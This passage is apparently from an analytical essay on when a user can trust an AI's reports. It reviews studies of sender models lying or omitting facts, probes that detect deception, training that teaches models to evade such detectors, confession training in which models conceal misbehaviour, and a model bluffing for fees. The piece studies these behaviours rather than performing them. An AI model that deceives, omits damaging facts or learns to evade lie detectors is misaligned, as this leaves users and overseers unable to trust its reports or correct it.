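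Coverage was also poor, since only 7.8% of the system's attempts at the second, harder set succeeded from start to finish. More recent models would probably succeed more often, but they would not necessarily choose better conditions.

People who do this work report the same shift in difficulty. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Their company sells this expertise, but Succinct reports the same from the customer's side in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. Claude produced the proofs with little human help, and the harder task was writing the definitions that everyone had to trust. The effort also exposed an error in Succinct's own paper, which had claimed a slightly stronger privacy guarantee than its protocol provides.

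She can check the condition without trusting the AI. She can read it, since it is usually much shorter than the proof, and she can run it on answers she knows are right and answers she knows are wrong. The second check would expose a condition that accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7.

Once she is satisfied with the condition, a proof restores the full value of the report it supports, even if the AI has lied to her before. An honest AI and a strategic one can both pass on a valid proof, so seeing one doesn't change h or improve the AI's reputation.

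### Checking some of the claims

Most reports mix checkable claims with uncheckable ones. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this with a game called MixTalk. One language model, the sender, knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It decides which facts to state and whether to state them truthfully. A second model, the receiver, can pay to check some of the facts and then estimates all of them.

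Tools can check only half of the facts, and the receiver can make two to four checks in the small version and three to eight in the large one, so it can check at most a third of them. The sender gains when the receiver is right about some facts and when the receiver overrates others. If a fully reliable check contradicts any claim, the sender loses all its reward from persuasion for that round.

To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues took one pair of models, Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, and changed the rules:

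| | No claim can be checked | Some claims can be checked | The receiver sees the truth of every stated claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about checkable facts | Rose sharply | Moderate | Nearly disappeared |
| Exaggeration about uncheckable facts | Rose sharply | Moderate | Not reported in words |
| Leaving facts out | Not reported in words | Moderate | The sender's main tactic |
| Receiver's accuracy | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
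| Receiver's suspicion of true claims | Highest | Middle | Lowest |

Checking mostly led the sender to omit facts instead of lying about them. Theory predicts that a sender with good evidence will show it and that receivers will assume the worst about anything missing, but this sender kept hiding bad facts even when it could not misstate them. The comparison is flawed because claims were also free when nothing could be checked, which gave the sender a second reason to make more of them. It also involves only one pair of models.

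Suspicion made receivers reject true statements. In the full tournament, GPT-5-mini ended up disagreeing with claims that carried 56% of the total importance, and true claims accounted for about two fifths of that. "Disagreeing" includes small adjustments, such as marking a 4 down to a 3. Even so, the most suspicious receiver got the best results in the small version of the game:

| Receiver | Accuracy | Cost of checks | Overall result | Importance of the true claims it rejected |
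|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.05 |

Each overall result is the accuracy minus the cost of the checks, apart from rounding. All five receivers were about equally accurate, so their results differed almost entirely because of their checking costs. GPT-4.1 mini rejected the fewest true claims, but its checks cost more than its answers were worth. Choosing what to check therefore mattered more than being trusting or suspicious. When the researchers gave Grok a summary of how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim, its checking costs in the large version fell by 19% and its overall result rose by 6%.

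Every round started afresh, so no receiver had ever caught its sender in a lie. Receivers were suspicious because they knew the sender's incentives. The experiment measures how far checks restore the value of particular claims. It does not show whether a series of successful checks would have made a receiver trust the claims it could not check. The theory of audits suggests that it would, but only if the sender could not tell which claims the receiver would check.

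### Reading the model itself

A lie detector for a language model looks for signs of deception in the numbers the model computes while it writes. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns a weighted sum of those numbers that tends to be higher when the model is deceiving than when it is honest. Once trained, the probe takes very little compute to run, so it can score every report.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tested linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B in situations such as hiding insider trading. A probe set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers. Ordinary conversations are an easy comparison, so the false-alarm rate might be higher for honest reports about security flaws or failed tests.

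Suppose the engineer had a detector that caught 95% of lies with 1% false alarms, and she deployed code only when the AI called it safe and the detector did not flag the report. At h = 0.66, the AI's reports would be worth 0.59 each, close to the 0.62 she would get from an AI she knew to be honest. Even a detector that caught only half of the lies would raise their value from 0.06 to 0.34. A lie detector would not help with honest mistakes, because an AI that has missed a flaw believes its own report.

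A detector, unlike a proof, could also restore trust in the source. The strategic AI lies on 18% of projects, so it should set off the better detector often. If twenty projects passed without an alarm, the lack of alarms alone would raise h from 66% to 99%. With the detector that catches half of the lies, h would still rise to 93%.

Those figures assume that every lie has the same independent chance of detection. If the detector always misses one kind of lie, a clean record is no evidence that the model hasn't told that kind. A developer also can't move a probe unchanged from one model to the next, because each model has its own internal numbers. The new probe needs new examples of lies, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda have shown how hard it is to establish that a model's false statement was a lie. Without such examples, nobody can measure the probe's error rate. Developers can also read a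 model's written reasoning, but it can leave out what shaped the answer, so finding nothing suspicious there is weak evidence of honesty.

Developers could also use a lie detector during training to teach a model not to lie. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. Under one training method, the model could learn to evade the detector and deceive more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector was accurate enough, or when the researchers limited how far training could move the model from its original behaviour. A different method, which learns from a fixed set of answers, kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

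The engineer therefore needs to know how the developer used a detector before she can interpret a lack of alarms. If training rewarded the model for not setting off the detector, twenty projects without an alarm might mean that the model is honest or that it has learned to lie without triggering one. A second detector that was not used in training would provide better evidence. Usually only the developer can arrange this, because outsiders rarely have access to a commercial model's internal numbers.

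### Asking the model to confess

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to admit misbehavior in a second message after each answer, listing the instructions it had followed or broken. Training rewarded this confession only for honesty. Admitting a violation did not lower the reward for the original answer, so the model gained nothing by hiding what it had done.

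On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure may make the model look more honest than it is, because it counts cases in which the model behaved well as successes. The model concealed 11% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in 40% of cases, but 44% if it misbehaved in only 10%. The researchers also found that training made confessions only modestly more honest, so the model was already confessing to much of its misbehaviour before training.

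A confession is easy to obtain and can reveal things that no outside test would, such as a shortcut the model took on purpose, but it cannot reveal a mistake the model has not noticed. It also depends on the model more than any check described so far, since it is one more unverified report. AISI testers asked models without this training about cheating after the fact and could not rely on the answers.

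An admission is more useful to the engineer than a denial. If the AI admits that it skipped the tests, she can believe it, because neither type of AI gains by inventing such a fault. She then knows which report to discard and can keep using the others. A denial from an AI she is 66% sure of adds little to the report it came with. Asking for confessions could raise her trust over time if she checked a sample of the denials and found them true.

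### Honesty when interests conflict

The engineer could test how honest a model is in general when lying would help it get what it wants, instead of checking its reports. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark for this from Crawford and Sobel's model, in which an official wants a budget 0.1 higher than the right figure. A language model plays the official. It learns the right figure and how much extra it wants, then sends one message. The researchers collected 39,569 messages from eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

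The models reported the true number plus the extra that their payoffs favoured, whereas the theory predicts that they would name a vague interval. When the extra was 0.01, 99.5% of their figures were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling them to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

The table compares the theory's best equilibrium with what the models did. Its last two columns assume that the reader's loss is the square of the error, and the final one assumes that the models always added exactly the extra they wanted:

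| Extra the sender wants | Information conveyed, in theory | Information conveyed by the models | Value the reader keeps, in theory | Value kept by a reader who believes the stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53% | 96% | 96% | over 99% |
| 0.04 | 33% | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.08 | 22% | 85% | 68% | 92% |
| 0.12 | 18% | 82% | 58% | 83% |

Even a naive reader would do better with these models than with a sender who followed the equilibrium strategy. A reader who knew how much extra the model was set to seek could subtract that amount from its report and recover nearly all the information. In practice, though, a user may not know how much an AI sales assistant's maker gains from each purchase.

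The models could have been more strategic. When the researchers told them how many intervals the theory allows, the four newer models, which reason before answering, named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the four older models almost never did.

These results do not establish that the models are honest types. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that their simulated reader learns to correct for exaggeration, and against such a reader, revealing the truth is also the most profitable strategy. Adopting the intervals raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 comparisons. The researchers write that the experiment does not show what the models would do "where vagueness pays". In *The Confidence Game*, where a false report was profitable, a language model told to maximise its fees bluffed on 56% of the hard tasks. Both types of AI could therefore score well on the benchmark,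 just as both would have given the fifty correct "safe" reports.

An automatic check can also make an accurate report useless by misreading it. The study's original software classified GPT-5.5 as conveying hardly any information under one condition, although 80% of the model's messages in that condition stated the seven theoretical intervals to six decimal places. The researchers found the error by searching the text of the messages directly.

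### Apologies between models

The remaining evidence is about what models do after wronging someone. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The copies were told how the previous round had ended. Each then decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and chose its next move. In a second experiment, a model that apologised could also take on some of the other's penalty points as compensation. Together the experiments produced 8,640 games.

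These are the results when the apologising model had just exploited a cooperative partner:

| Model | Cooperated after apologising | Partner cooperated | Offered compensation, second experiment | Cooperated after compensating | Partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
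| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

How well an apology predicted cooperation varied by model. Claude cooperated 73% of the time when it apologised and 41% when it did not, so its apology gave some information. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated, but they also apologised almost every time, so their apologies were uninformative. After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated in 49% of the games in which it apologised and 94% of those in which it did not. The model's identity alone would often have predicted its next move better than an apology alone.

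Some of the mismatches look like confusion. In one game, Claude proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection, and then both chose it. A partner who sees only the broken promise can't tell such a mix-up from a lie.

Compensation did not make apologies more reliable in general. Claude and its partner both cooperated in 3 of the 14 games in which Claude paid compensation, and in 9 of the 16 in which it apologised without paying. With so few games the difference could be chance, but it does not support the idea that paying shows good faith. By Spence's logic these payments should be weak evidence of good faith, because the experiment ended after the next move and the points a model gave up had no other effect. If an AI's developer paid customers real money after a false report, the signal would be more credible, but it would be evidence about the developer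 rather than the AI.

Cooperation is better evidence than the apology before it. In the standard version of this game, a player who cooperates gives up 2 points if the partner also cooperates and 4 if the partner defects. A player that cared only about its own score would not do that in a round it believed was the last. The engineer can run a similar test on an AI that has lied to her by giving it tasks where falsely reporting "safe" would benefit it and where she can find out the truth afterwards. Each honest report of a flaw on such a task would raise h, provided the AI could not tell these tasks from the rest of its work.
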